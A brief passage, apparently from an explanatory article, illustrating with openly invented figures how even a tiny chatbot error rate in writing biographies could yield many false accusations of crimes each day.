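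Even a very low error rate could affect many people. If chatbots wrote ten million biographies a day, and one in 100,000 blamed its subject for someone else's crime, that would be 100 false accusations a day. These figures are invented for illustration.
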